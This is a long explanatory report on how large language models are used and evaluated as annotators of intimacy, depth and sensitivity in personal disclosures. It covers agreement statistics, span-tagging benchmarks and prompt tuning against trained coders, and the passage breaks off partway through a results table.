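# Large language models as annotators of intimacy and sensitivity in personal disclosures

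## What is being labelled, and how agreement is measured

A self-disclosure is a statement in which a person reveals something about themselves, whether a fact, an opinion, an experience or a feeling. People disclose things to friends and doctors, in online support groups and, increasingly, to chatbots, and they type far more of these disclosures than any research team could read. Researchers therefore give much of the reading to large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They prompt a model to find the disclosures in a text or to rate how personal the text is, and they treat its answers as data. A model used this way is called an LLM annotator. The quality of its answers depends on what the labels mean and what counts as a correct label.

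### Breadth and depth

Definitions in psychology usually require disclosure to be voluntary. *Personally speaking* (Ferland, Qu and Koutstaal, 2026) includes this condition, as does First Look's *Social Penetration Theory*, a companion page to a communication textbook. But coders can't see anyone's motives in a transcript, so in practice they label the statement itself.

Much of the vocabulary for comparing disclosures comes from social penetration theory, which the psychologists Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor set out in 1973 to explain how relationships deepen. They pictured the self as an onion. Breadth is the range of topics a person opens up about, and depth is how close to the centre they go. *What to Say When Seeking Support Online* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, 2020) describes three layers: an outer layer of biographical data such as name, age and gender; a middle layer of attitudes,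 values and opinions; and a core of beliefs, needs and fears. First conversations stay mostly in the outer layer, according to Macmillan's textbook *Opening Your Self to Others*. People ask for a name and a home town, and opinions about music or food lie one layer further in.

The layers are hard to apply. Pan and colleagues put values in the intermediate layer when they explain the theory, but in the core when they write the posts for their experiment. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation*, which reports an experiment with an AI counsellor, places a person's experiences in the outer layers. Taken literally, that would put both a holiday and an assault there. So anyone who wants to count deep disclosures has to write their own rules for what "deep" means.

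### Depth, intimacy, sensitivity and identifiability

Two invented messages help distinguish four properties of a disclosure that people tend to confuse. One person writes, "I have never told anyone this, but when my father died I was relieved." Another writes, "I run the only bakery in Little Marden and open at seven."

Depth is how far a disclosure goes from public facts towards private and vulnerable matters. The message about the father is very deep, and the baker's is shallow. Intimacy is how personal or close a text feels to the person reading it, and sensitivity is how private readers judge the content to be. The message about the father would rate far higher on both. Identifiability is how easily someone can work out from a text who wrote it. The baker's message would rate higher on this measure, because a stranger could find the baker in an afternoon, whereas thousands of people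 could have written about their father in those words.

Real readers also judge the more private disclosures to be the less identifying ones. Before their experiment, Pan and colleagues asked 113 students to rate the privacy of support-seeking posts on an 11-point scale. Posts that disclosed fears and beliefs averaged 5.25, and posts that gave a location, a field of study and a job averaged 4.04. This gap is modest next to the spread of the ratings (standard deviations of about 3), and the score combined how private the content was with how likely the students would be to share it. In the experiment itself, 703 students found people who gave their location and job less anonymous than people who disclosed fears and beliefs.

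The message about the father is high in depth, intimacy and sensitivity, but the three don't always occur together. "Good night, my darling" is intimate but discloses almost nothing. *Quantifying Intimacy in Language* (Pei and Jurgens, 2020) argues that disclosure is only part of intimacy, because people also signal closeness through terms of address, informality and in-group vocabulary. A salary or a blood-test result, stated as a bare fact with no attitude or fear attached, has little depth, but many people would still keep it to themselves.

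Some researchers build these distinctions into their labels. Ferland and colleagues separate the topic of a disclosure from its intimacy, since thoughts about one's body are usually more intimate than preferences about food. In their work on *CALICO*, a software system for annotation, Yuan, Gu and colleagues (2026) used messages to AI companions that two coders had labelled separately for level of disclosure, depth, intimacy and whether the disclosure amounted to a confession. Other researchers ask a single question, so their labels combine these qualities.

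### Three tasks, and how people do them

Suppose someone types, "Sorry I'm late, my anxiety is bad again, what time is the call?" A model can label this disclosure in three ways. It can tag the span, meaning the exact words that carry the disclosure ("my anxiety is bad again"). It can assign the whole message a level from a short ordered list. Or it can rate a longer text that contains the message, such as a forum post or conversation, on a numerical scale.

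*The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) assigns each message one of three levels of self-disclosure. The level is high if the message contains personal, sensitive or emotionally vulnerable content, low if it mentions the user without anything sensitive, and none otherwise. The researchers prompted Llama 3-70B, a Meta model from 2024, with guidelines from earlier work on mental-health disclosure in social media. Their definition of "high" combines sensitivity and depth, so the label doesn't show which of the two led to the rating.

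People did this kind of labelling before language models did, using a codebook of written definitions, labels and decision rules. A research team chooses the unit to be coded, trains its coders on examples, has them label the same material independently, and measures how often they agree before dividing up the rest. In *Engagement and Disclosures in LLM-Powered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises* (2025), the unit was one turn by a participant, and four trained undergraduates marked each turn high or low on descriptive intimacy (roughly, facts about oneself) and evaluative intimacy (roughly, feelings and judgements). To code how supportive and polite their participants' replies were, Pan and colleagues had three students label about 30% of the replies independently, settled disagreements by discussion, and split the remainder among the three.

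A codebook can also break depth into smaller judgements. *Alter egos alter engagement*, a study of disclosure to chatbots, follows a scheme by Barak and Gluck-Ofri in which the coder cuts each response into statements, sorts them into information, thoughts and feelings, and rates each category at one of three depths. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) similarly has a language model judge whether informational, cognitive and emotional disclosure are each absent, shallow or deep, then combines the three judgements into one score. A message scores 0 if all three are absent, 1 if at least one is present but none is deep, 2 if exactly one is deep, and 3 if two or more are deep.

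Under that rule, the baker would score 1. The message about the father would score 3 if the model judged both the fact and the feeling deep, and 2 if it judged only the feeling deep. A fact stated with no opinion or emotion can never score above 2, however grave it is. This is a defensible definition of depth, but a reader of the final scores could easily miss it because it is built into the scoring rule.

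### From training a model to prompting one

Before prompting became practical, researchers who wanted automatic ratings of intimacy had to train a model to produce them. In the standard example, Pei and Jurgens chose to rate questions, because a question invites the other person to reveal something and because intimate questions are known to bring people closer. They collected 2,247 questions from 41 question-centred Reddit forums and 150 more from books, films and Twitter.

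Annotators saw four questions at a time and picked the most intimate and the least intimate, instead of rating each question from 1 to 5. This method is called best-worst scaling. The two picks determine which question is more intimate in five of the six possible pairs. Each question appeared in at least 12 of the 8,563 sets, and a ranking algorithm used the pairwise comparisons to give each question a score between −1 and 1.

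The wording of the task took several rounds. In pilots with seven annotators, simply asking for the most intimate question caused confusion, partly because people had no working definition of intimacy and partly because they imagined different settings. The final version asked which question could lead to the most "intimate, deep and personal" response in an appropriate setting. This helped people agree, but it also made depth part of what counted as intimacy. After three rounds of training, the two authors labelled the whole set themselves.

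Pei and Jurgens first trained RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that is tiny by present standards, on three million unlabelled questions, then fine-tuned it on those labels. On Reddit questions not used in training, its scores correlated with the human scores at 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect linear match. A model using only counts of words and short phrases reached 0.51, and one using only topics reached 0.62, so intimacy is more than subject matter. The fine-tuned RoBERTa did worse outside Reddit, with correlations of 0.67 on questions from books, 0.66 on Twitter and 0.52 on films, though there were only 50 questions from each. Pei and Jurgens then applied it to 80.5 million questions and found, among other things, that questions containing hedges or swear words tend to be more intimate.

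That careful work produced a model of what two people found intimate in questions. Anyone who wanted to rate something else, such as fears in messages to a chatbot, had to collect new labels and train again. Prompting removed that step, because changing the concept now means rewriting a paragraph of the prompt. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) describes how earlier text analysis relied on word lists, topic models and trained classifiers, while a researcher can now put definitions, examples and background into one prompt and have a model apply the codebook directly. A prompt with instructions but no labelled examples is called zero-shot.

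Human labels are still necessary, but mostly for checking. Yuan and colleagues had two coders label about 330 user messages each, a fraction of what Pei and Jurgens needed, and used the labels to test and improve their prompts. Prompting is convenient, but the model has already picked up a notion of intimacy from an enormous amount of text, whereas RoBERTa learned its notion from labels that anyone can inspect. The codebook has to override the prompted model's notion wherever the two differ, and the only way to find out whether it has is to compare the model's labels with people's.

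### Accuracy, kappa, alpha, F1 and correlation

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of items on which the model's label matches the reference label. Between two people, the same quantity is called raw or percentage agreement. It is easy to understand but can easily mislead for deep disclosures, because they are usually rare.

Take a coder and a model who each read 100 messages. Each marks 10 as deep, and they share 5 of them.

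| | Model: deep | Model: not deep |
|---|---|---|
| **Coder: deep** | 5 | 5 |
| **Coder: not deep** | 5 | 85 |

They agree on 5 + 85 = 90 messages, so raw agreement is 90%. But two people who each marked 10 messages at random would agree a lot too. Both would say "deep" 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time and both would say "not deep" 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, which makes 82% by luck alone. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room the pair has covered:

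κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative if the two annotators disagree systematically. The 1977 Landis and Koch scale, reproduced in *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), counts 0.41 to 0.60 as moderate. The same paper gives 0.67 as the usual minimum for drawing research conclusions. James (2026) warns in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to these statistics, that no such threshold is universally accepted. The verbal labels can also overstate agreement, since "moderate" here means that the coder had passed over half of what the model flagged.

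Very different annotators can reach the same 90% raw agreement. A model that never marks anything as deep would also match the coder on 90 messages, but its kappa would be 0. If the coder and the model each marked 50 of the 100 messages as deep, and 45 of those were the same, raw agreement would again be 90% but kappa would be 0.80. In four of Nakamura and colleagues' tasks, fewer than 14% of labels were positive, and three human coders had raw agreement above 85% but a chance-corrected score below 0.45.

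That score was Krippendorff's alpha, which is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works for any number of coders, even when each has labelled only some of the items, and on an ordered scale it can count small disagreements as less serious than large ones. Weighted kappa can also do this for two coders. With two coders, unordered labels and nothing missing, alpha and kappa are close but not identical, because alpha pools the two coders' labels and corrects for sample size. James is therefore not quite right to call them mathematically equivalent in this case. In the example, alpha is 0.447 and kappa is 0.444.

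F1 measures how well the model finds one category by combining precision and recall. For "deep", precision is the share of the model's "deep" labels that match the coder's, and recall is the share of the coder's "deep" labels that the model also assigned. Both are 5 out of 10 in the example, so F1 is 0.50 for "deep", while it is 0.94 for "not deep". Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two, 0.72, and gives the rare category as much weight as the common one. The model that never assigns "deep" gets a macro-F1 of 0.47 despite its 90% accuracy.

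F1 is also the usual measure of agreement on spans. One annotator's spans are the reference and the other's are the prediction, and the strict version counts only exact matches. If a coder tags "my anxiety is bad again" and a model tags "anxiety is bad again", strict F1 gives no credit for the overlap.

For numerical ratings, researchers mostly report a correlation, either Pearson's r, which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, or Spearman's rho, which measures how similarly they rank the texts. A correlation ignores any constant offset. If a model rates every post one point more intimate than the coder does, the correlation is 1 even though their ratings never match. That offset may be harmless when the ratings are used only to rank posts, but it would cause a serious error in a claim such as "a third of users disclose something highly intimate".

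### What the coders' own agreement allows

All of these scores measure agreement with someone's labels, and someone else might have labelled differently. Suppose two trained coders reach a kappa of 0.50 with each other. If a model also reaches 0.50 with each of them, it is behaving much like a third coder, and the low-looking score is not a sign of failure. If it reaches 0.90 with one of them, it has mostly learned that coder's habits and will disagree with the other about as much as the first coder does. This is a practical problem for intimacy, where Yuan and colleagues found so much disagreement between their two coders that they scored the model against each one separately. The problem is different when the reference is a survey of ordinary readers, because they give opinions about privacy and have no codebook to judge their answers against.

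Models tend to do worse on labels that people find hard to agree on. In *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation*, Goodall, Shilton and colleagues (2026) had two people and seven models mark six kinds of synchronised behaviour, such as singing or marching, in descriptions of rituals. The two people had 89% raw agreement and a mean kappa of 0.57. The models' F1 scores tended to be higher for behaviours on which the people agreed more (correlation 0.61, though over only six behaviours). However, high agreement between people did not guarantee a high model score. On singing, the two people reached a kappa of 0.92, while the best model had an F1 of 0.75.

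Nakamura and colleagues got results more favourable to the models on 14 political science tasks. On the seven tasks where the human coders agreed better, their average alpha was 0.61, and 12 of the 13 models had alphas between 0.47 and 0.64 with the humans. On the other seven, the human average was 0.28, and the same 12 models had alphas between 0.29 and 0.44. But the three coders were the study's authors, who had no training on the codebooks and didn't discuss hard cases, and they say a trained team would probably have set a higher benchmark. Neither study involved personal disclosures, so the figures don't carry over, but the reason for reporting human agreement next to model agreement still applies.

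In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled every conversation turn, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the items. How often a model matched the most common label depended heavily on how many of the five had chosen it. Dropping disputed messages to get a "clean" test set would therefore overstate how well a model agrees with people.

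Agreement between human coders is not a strict limit on how well a model can agree with them, as James points out. Each coder's labels reflect personal habits and mistakes. Averaging over many coders cancels out much of this, so a model can match the group's combined label better than the coders match each other. Clearer instructions can also raise human agreement. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote one vague codebook with clearer definitions and explicit rules for mixed cases, alpha among the three humans rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models improved too. Two small models from 2024 got worse, apparently because they couldn't handle the longer instructions.

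Higher agreement shows only that annotators apply the scheme consistently (reliability), and no agreement statistic can show whether the scheme captures what it should (validity). If two coders mark a message as deep whenever it contains the word "feel", they will agree perfectly with each other and with any competent model given the same rule. But they will also mark "I feel like pizza" as deep and miss "I was relieved when my father died".

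## Benchmarks for tagging disclosures word by word

Of the three labelling tasks, span tagging produces the easiest output to check. If a model highlights "my anxiety is bad again", anyone can read the post and judge whether the highlight makes sense, but if it only rates the post 4 out of 5 for intimacy, its reasons are unclear.

Much of the work comes from researchers who want to warn people before they post, or to strip personal details from text before it reaches a company's servers. They usually use the term personally identifiable information (PII), which covers names, addresses and account numbers and, in wider definitions, a person's health, age or job. Their categories therefore record the topic of a disclosure but rarely how intimate it is.

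### One post, four scores

A tagging benchmark consists of a list of categories, a set of texts in which annotators have marked every stretch that fits one of them, and a rule for deciding when a model's span matches an annotator's. Take this invented post:

"I'm 34 and live in Leeds. My wife left in March. I've been signed off with depression since, and I still lay two places at dinner."

Suppose the codebook has categories for age, location, relationships, physical health and mental health, and a coder and a model tag the post like this:

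| Coder | Model | Exact match | Partial match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age: "I'm 34" | Age: "I'm 34" | yes | yes |
| Location: "live in Leeds" | Location: "Leeds" | no | yes |
| Relationships: "My wife left in March" | Relationships: "wife left" | no | yes |
| Mental health: "signed off with depression" | Physical health: "signed off with depression" | no | no |

*Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) uses exact matching, which requires a span's category, start and end to all match. One of the model's four spans passes, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.25. Under partial matching, any overlap with a span of the same category is enough. Three of the four pass, and F1 is 0.75.

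*REDACT* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for personal information, reports both scores and treats the partial-match score as the main one, because boundaries can vary even when the detection is correct. That seems right for this post, where "Leeds" is as good an answer as "live in Leeds". But under partial matching, a model that highlighted the entire post four times, once for each of the coder's four categories, would get a perfect 1.00. *REDACT* also has a "fuzzy" rule, which requires the overlap to cover at least half of the shorter span, but this wouldn't lower the model's score, because each of the coder's spans would lie wholly inside the model's.

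Counting characters does penalize a model that highlights everything. *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* (Semin, Dušek and Kasner, 2026) gives credit in proportion to the characters that the two sets of spans share. If the category has to match too, the model in the table scores 0.36 and the model that highlights everything scores 0.23.

*Automated Annotation of Privacy Information in User Interactions with Large Language Models* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the most generous rule. It counts two phrases as a match if one contains the other or if they share a long enough sequence of words, and it doesn't compare their categories. Under this rule, the model in the table scores 1.00. The same four tags scored 0.25, 0.36 and 0.75 under the earlier rules, so an F1 score for span tagging means little unless the matching rule is known.

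The definitions behind the labels can affect scores even more than the matching rule. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* scored the same predictions on the same texts against two sets of labels. Recall was up to 69 percentage points lower against the original labels of AI4Privacy, a public dataset, than against the unified labels.

### The Reddit benchmark of 2024

In *Reducing Privacy Risks in Online Self-Disclosures with Language Models*, Dou, Krsek and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark specifically for self-disclosure, with 19 categories. Thirteen cover attributes such as age, gender, location, appearance, partners and pets, and six cover experiences involving health, mental health, family, education, work and money. Annotators marked about 4,800 spans in about 2,400 Reddit posts.

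The list suits its purpose, which was to help people notice what they reveal about themselves. But it has no category for a fear, a regret or an opinion, which is a gap for anyone interested in depth. "When my father died I was relieved" would probably get a family tag, and "my father plays golf" might get the same one.

The team fine-tuned models on these labels, and the best of them reached an F1 of about 0.66 with partial matching. GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, reached about 0.58 when prompted. That eight-point gap was measured on an earlier generation of models, but the 0.66 still shows how hard the task was, even for a model trained on the benchmark's own labels and scored leniently.

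### Disclosures in chatbot queries

Reddit users mostly write under pseudonyms, so the main worry is that someone will identify them. People who log in to a chatbot have already identified themselves to the provider. Zeng and colleagues argue that a leak in this setting is therefore anything new that the provider learns about the user, including plans, preferences and opinions. If a user mentions travelling in the next few days, "traveling" is a privacy phrase, though it identifies nobody. A remark about where an unrelated person named David works is not, since the provider learns nothing about the user from it.

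They used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to label 249,000 queries in four steps. The model decided whether each query leaked private information, then collected categories of such information from a sample of the data. Next, it extracted phrases with those categories in its prompt, and wrote a sentence stating what each phrase revealed. The English queries came from ShareGPT, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The Chinese queries came from conversations between two people, with the first speaker treated as the user, so the Chinese half of the dataset is weaker evidence about how people talk to chatbots.

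To check the labels, the team extracted 351 private phrases by hand from 200 samples. When they asked GPT-4o for the private phrases with a simple prompt, its precision was 0.88 but its recall was 0.65, so it missed about a third of them. Adding the category list raised recall to 0.97. With two further filtering rules, F1 reached 0.94, up from 0.75 for the simple prompt.

Recall was low because GPT-4o, as Zeng and colleagues observed, treated "privacy" as information that could identify someone. It found common attributes such as gender but was worse at finding details of a user's situation or intentions. In this report's terms, it was tagging identifiability rather than sensitivity. Giving it a fuller description of what to look for corrected this.

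On the same dataset, small fine-tuned models outperformed a much larger prompted one. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from 2024 with 72 billion parameters, got an F1 of 0.51 in English and 0.59 in Chinese from a prompt alone, and adding five examples to the prompt barely helped. Llama-3.2-1B, about one-seventieth the size, reached 0.58 and 0.67 after fine-tuning. The best fine-tuned model, Qwen2.5-7B, reached 0.65 and 0.74. Presidio, a standard PII detector from Microsoft, scored only about 0.2 in both languages, which shows how different these disclosures are from names and phone numbers.

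However, the GPT-4o pipeline produced both the reference labels for this comparison and the training data. The fine-tuned models could learn from tens of thousands of examples what the pipeline labels as private and how long its phrases tend to be, while the prompted models had only a general description and at most five examples. Part of the gap must reflect what the fine-tuned models learned about the pipeline's labeling patterns, but the scores alone can't show how much.

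### Do prompted models still trail?

*CAPID* (Ponomarenko, Abedini and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful test of word-by-word tagging because it scores the same models on text like their training data and on text from real people. The team generated 2,307 short personal stories with GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5, each followed by a question, and had five trained annotators correct the labels. The categories, adapted partly from Dou and colleagues, include health, beliefs, relationships and sexual orientation. The CAPID team fine-tuned two small Llama models on 2,107 of the stories, then tested them on the other 200 and on 150 real queries from Reddit. The span score gives credit when a model's tagged span partly overlaps the labelled one.

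| Model | Generated stories: F1 | Reddit: precision | Reddit: recall | Reddit: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompted | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, prompted | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.81 |

On the generated stories the fine-tuned model has a clear lead over GPT-4.1-mini. On Reddit the lead disappears, and the two models make different mistakes. GPT-4.1-mini tags more words that the annotators left alone, while the fine-tuned model misses more of what they marked. For a privacy warning, where a missed disclosure costs more than an unnecessary highlight, the prompted model might be the better choice. (It would also mean sending the text to OpenAI, which is what Ponomarenko and colleagues wanted to avoid.)

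Fine-tuning did keep its advantage in judging whether a detail was needed to answer the user's query. Accuracy on Reddit was 0.80 with fine-tuning, against 0.69 for GPT-4.1-mini. This makes sense, because most models can already recognize health disclosures reasonably well, whereas the team defined "needed for the answer" specifically for this dataset and trained annotators to apply it.

Other results from 2026 are similar, though they concern identifiers more than intimate disclosures. *Surrogate Substitution Preserves PHI Detectability* (2026), a study of health information in documents, ran GPT-5 without examples on 199 documents from seven benchmarks. GPT-5 had the highest F1 of the detectors tested, 0.79 with exact matching and 0.85 with overlap. It beat a RoBERTa tagger trained on medical records, though a tagger trained on each of the seven benchmarks would have been a stronger baseline.

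Prompted models make many errors even on these easier targets. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) tested them on tutoring transcripts, where a number may be part of an exercise or part of someone's address. Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3 Pro both reached an F1 of about 0.82. In its best configuration, Claude was correct on 93% of the spans it tagged but found only 73% of the identifiers.

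Examples in the prompt don't always help. *ReCoPII* (2026) tested models on KDPII, a Korean dataset with 19 types of personal information, and scored them by exact match. The best prompted model, GPT-4o-mini, got 0.63 with three examples. On a second, synthetic test set, the same model scored 0.61 without examples and 0.51 with the same three from KDPII. The synthetic set contains details that a tagger is supposed to leave untagged, so the examples may have taught the model to tag too much. Each condition ran only once, but a ten-point drop is a good reason to test examples before relying on them.

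It's no longer safe to assume that prompted models perform worse than fine-tuned ones. Fine-tuning still helps when the new texts resemble the training texts and follow the same labelling conventions, and it helps small models a great deal. For a researcher with a new kind of text and no labels, a capable prompted model is probably as good a starting point as a fine-tuned one. The evidence for personal disclosures is thin and rests largely on 150 Reddit queries and one inexpensive model from 2025.

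### Wrong edges and altered words

Boundary errors are common partly because disclosures, unlike names, have no obvious start and end. In "I've been signed off with depression since", the disclosure could begin at "I've", "signed" or "depression", so a codebook needs a rule for where to start. GPT-5's scores on health documents rose by only 0.07 when overlapping spans counted as correct, which suggests that boundaries are a modest problem for identifiers. The difference is likely to be larger for experiences, which people describe in whole clauses.

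Generative models also make an error that older taggers can't. RoBERTa attaches a label to each token (a word or a piece of one) in the text it receives, so its labels can't drift away from the words. A chatbot model can only write new text, and a program then has to work out which part of the original it meant. Semin and colleagues describe three ways of arranging this:

- The model copies out the whole text and puts tags around the spans.
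- The model gives the position where each span starts and ends.
- The model writes out only the words of each span, and a program searches for them in the original.

Copying fails because models tend to correct what they copy. If someone writes "been depresed since march" and the model returns "been depressed since March", the search finds nothing. Under exact scoring, a correct detection then counts as both a missed disclosure and a false alarm. Forum posts and chat messages are full of typing errors, so this could easily distort a disclosure benchmark. And if "my mum" occurs five times in a post, searching for those words doesn't show which occurrence the model tagged. Positions fail because models are bad at counting characters.

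Researchers have several ways to limit this problem. *REDACT* asks models for the words instead of their positions and normalises the output before scoring it. *CARE-SD* (2026), a system for labelling interview answers, requires a verbatim quotation for each category it assigns, though the model may still copy it inaccurately. Approximate searching recovers some altered spans but may match the wrong ones.

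LogitMatch, a stricter remedy from Semin and colleagues, prevents the model from producing a span that isn't in the text. When the model begins to write a span, the method blocks every token that doesn't occur in the input, then allows only tokens that continue the matching passage or end the span. This requires control over how the model generates each token, so it works for models that researchers run themselves. Across four tasks, copying the whole text with tags was the most reliable of the existing approaches, and LogitMatch was competitive with it. None of the tasks involved disclosures, but tagging disclosures involves the same copying problem.

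### Disclosures that no span captures

In the invented post, the line "I still lay two places at dinner" reveals loneliness, and perhaps a hope that the wife will come back, without naming either. The coder and the model both left it untagged, so every scoring rule counts this as full agreement. A benchmark can detect that a model missed a disclosure only if the benchmark's annotators tagged it.

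Some researchers write their codebooks to exclude such lines. Zeng and colleagues told GPT-4o to extract a phrase only if it was evidently connected to the user, and to ignore anything speculative. This makes the labels more consistent, because people disagree about what a line implies, but it also removes some of the most intimate material, since people often approach painful subjects indirectly. A disclosure can also build up over several sentences that each reveal little, so that no single stretch of words is the right one to highlight.

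The opposite error is to tag words that look like a disclosure but don't describe the writer. Chatbot logs contain a lot of fiction, in which "I" may be an invented character. *Beyond Direct Identifiers* (2026), which estimates how many people fit a set of disclosures, uses a special version of its prompt for two public collections of chatbot conversations, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. This version requires disclosures to be about the user, because details about invented characters would otherwise fill the results.

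### What authors say about their own posts

Annotators have to guess whether a statement is true of the person who wrote it, but the writer knows. For *Measuring, Modeling, and Helping People Account for Privacy Risks in Online Self-Disclosures*, Krsek, Kabra and colleagues (2024) therefore interviewed 21 Reddit users, each of whom ran a disclosure detector on two of their own posts. The team included everyone who wrote the Reddit benchmark paper.

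The detector tagged 851 spans, and the participants accepted 58% of them. They objected to tags on hypothetical statements and on details that weren't true, and to tags that covered far more words than the disclosure itself. They also named kinds of disclosure that the detector had missed.

These objections have different implications for a benchmark. An over-long tag is an ordinary mistake that a trained coder would probably object to as well. But if a man who lives in Bradford protects himself by writing that he lives in Leeds, a careful coder and a good model will both tag "live in Leeds" and agree perfectly. He will still reject the tag, because he has disclosed nothing. A better model could not fix this from the text alone, so the result remains relevant even though the detector is now old.

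Matching annotators' spans is therefore a different goal from matching what writers regard as disclosure. The 58% depends on both the detector's plain mistakes and cases where a coder would have agreed with the detector rather than the writer, so it doesn't measure the difference between the two goals. Separating these cases would require coders' labels for the same posts. The figure also covers only the spans the detector found, so it resembles precision and provides no estimate of recall. There were few participants, and they may have been less inclined to see a problem because they were judging posts they had already decided to write.

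The people who wrote the posts aren't a perfect reference either. They can say whether a detail is true, but a stranger may be better placed to notice what it reveals. Krsek and colleagues found that the detector alerted some participants to risks they hadn't known about, and that people's judgements depended on where they were posting, what others disclose there and who they feared might recognise them.

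## Agreement with trained coders on depth and intimacy

Tags rarely record depth or intimacy, so researchers usually test a model's judgements of them against those of people they have trained on a codebook. The comparison is most informative when two coders label the same messages separately, because their disagreements show how much the codebook leaves to the coders' judgement.

### Two coders and one codebook

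Yuan and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of this kind while testing CALICO, annotation software they designed for researchers who know their codebook well but have little practice writing prompts. It turns the codebook into one prompt for each property to be coded, and researchers can read and edit every prompt before running it.

Working separately, coder A labelled 333 messages to AI companions and coder B labelled 330. They didn't label every message for all four properties (level, depth, intimacy and confession), so the number of labels per property ranged from 124 to 330.

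Coders A and B gave the same label to 67.4% of messages on level but to only 34.8% on intimacy. The intimacy figure is worse if they had fewer labels to choose from, because chance agreement would be higher. Two people picking at random would agree 33% of the time with three equally common labels and 20% of the time with five.

For example, two coders could disagree about the invented message "I still haven't told my sister I lost the job." One might rate it as highly intimate because the writer shares a secret kept from a close relative. The other might rate it low because the writer states a fact and expresses no feeling. Both would be following the codebook unless it has a rule about secrets.

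Coders in other studies have agreed more closely. In *Engagement and Disclosures in LLM-Powered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises*, four undergraduate coders trained for two weeks, with four workshops, before their agreement was measured. They agreed on about 79% of turns for each kind of intimacy, with average kappas of 0.57 for descriptive and 0.63 for evaluative intimacy. They only had to choose between high and low, which makes agreement easier. The coders in the CARE-SD interview study also agreed closely. The 34.8% figure comes from two people using one codebook, so it does not establish a limit on how consistently people can code intimacy.

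### What the model scored from the codebook alone

Yuan and colleagues gave gpt-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, a zero-shot prompt written from the codebook. They then tuned the prompt separately on each coder's labels. The table gives the percentage of held-out labels that the model matched, averaged over three random splits.

| Property | Coder A: zero-shot | Coder A: tuned | Coder B: zero-shot | Coder B: tuned |
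|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 68.1 | 70.0 | 61.7 | 76.6 |
| Confession | 52.6 | 82.0 | 49.6 | 50.1 |
| Depth | 61.0 | 58.7 | 58.2 | 61.2 |
| Intimacy | 52.2 | 75.5 | 54.9 | 66.0 |
| Mean | 58.5 | 71.5 | 56.1 | 63.5 |

The untuned model agreed with each coder on level about as often as the coders agreed with each other. It matched A on 68% of messages and B on 62%, while A and B matched each other on 67%.

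On intimacy, the untuned model matched each coder on more than half the messages, while the coders matched each other on barely a third. The comparison is rough because the percentages come from partly different sets of messages. The model can agree with each coder more often than they agree with each other because it can match A on some of the disputed messages and B on others. This doesn't show that the model codes intimacy better than the people do, since its labels fall somewhere between two readings of the codebook and reproduce neither well.

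Larger models did no better with the untuned prompt. In a repeat of the intimacy test for coder A, gpt-5.5 matched 45.3% of the labels, Google's gemini-3.1-pro 38.4%, and Qwen3-8B, a small open model, 37.1%. All three were below gpt-5.4-mini's 52.2%. After tuning, gpt-5.5 had the highest score of the four, 78.3%, and gemini-3.1-pro reached 73.0%. The large models had scored low because the untuned prompt lacked information about how coder A understood intimacy. Qwen3-8B improved only to 57.9%, so model capability does matter once the prompt contains the right rules.

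### Tuning a prompt on one coder's labels

Tuning a prompt changes the instructions but not the model. ReflectAgent, a method developed by Yuan and colleagues, works in rounds. The model labels a set of training messages with the current prompt. A second component reads the mistakes and writes general rules that would have prevented them. Each rule includes the labels it separates, typical cues and a plain-language instruction. An invented example is that a hardship told as a joke still counts as intimate. ReflectAgent then adds the rules to the prompt and tests it on separate validation messages. If the score drops by more than half a percentage point, ReflectAgent returns to the earlier prompt.

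The method needs few training labels. The team used 15% of each set for training, 42% for validation and 43% for the final test. That is about 50 training messages for a property with 330 labelled messages, and about 19 for one with 124. But the coder also has to label the validation messages, so more than half of the coder's labels go into choosing the prompt.

Average accuracy rose by 13.0 percentage points for coder A and 7.4 for coder B, but the gains varied widely between properties. Accuracy on confession rose by 29.4 points for A and only half a point for B. Perhaps A followed a simple rule that ReflectAgent could put into words while B decided case by case, but the scores can't confirm that.

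Depth was the only property that got worse, dropping from 61.0% to 58.7% for coder A. The drop is well within the noise, since the zero-shot score had a standard deviation of 6.6 points across the three splits. The more informative result is that depth hardly improved for either coder. This may be because the coders applied the depth labels inconsistently, in which case no rule could reliably predict them. Having each coder relabel some of the messages a few weeks later would test this.

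The team also calculated macro-F1 for one of the three splits, and it was lower than the average accuracy in 12 of the 16 comparisons. For coder A's intimacy labels, tuning raised macro-F1 by 11 points, from 0.53 to 0.64, while accuracy rose by 23 points. This suggests that much of the improvement came on the labels A used most. Rare labels are often the important ones in a study of disclosure, so the accuracy gain probably overstates how much more useful the tuned prompt would be.

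The same coders also labelled the chatbot's replies for seven listening strategies. Tuning with ReflectAgent raised micro-F1, which pools the decisions on all seven labels, from 71.6% to 73.2% for A and from 61.3% to 68.8% for B.

ReflectAgent was not the most accurate of the four methods the team tried on coder A's labels. The other three were existing methods. OPRO has a language model propose new prompts based on earlier results, GEPA has a model reflect on what went wrong and revise the prompt, and MIPROv2 searches for a good combination of instructions and labelled examples.

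| Property | Zero-shot | OPRO | GEPA | MIPROv2 | ReflectAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 68.1 | 72.4 | 74.8 | 72.2 | 70.0 |
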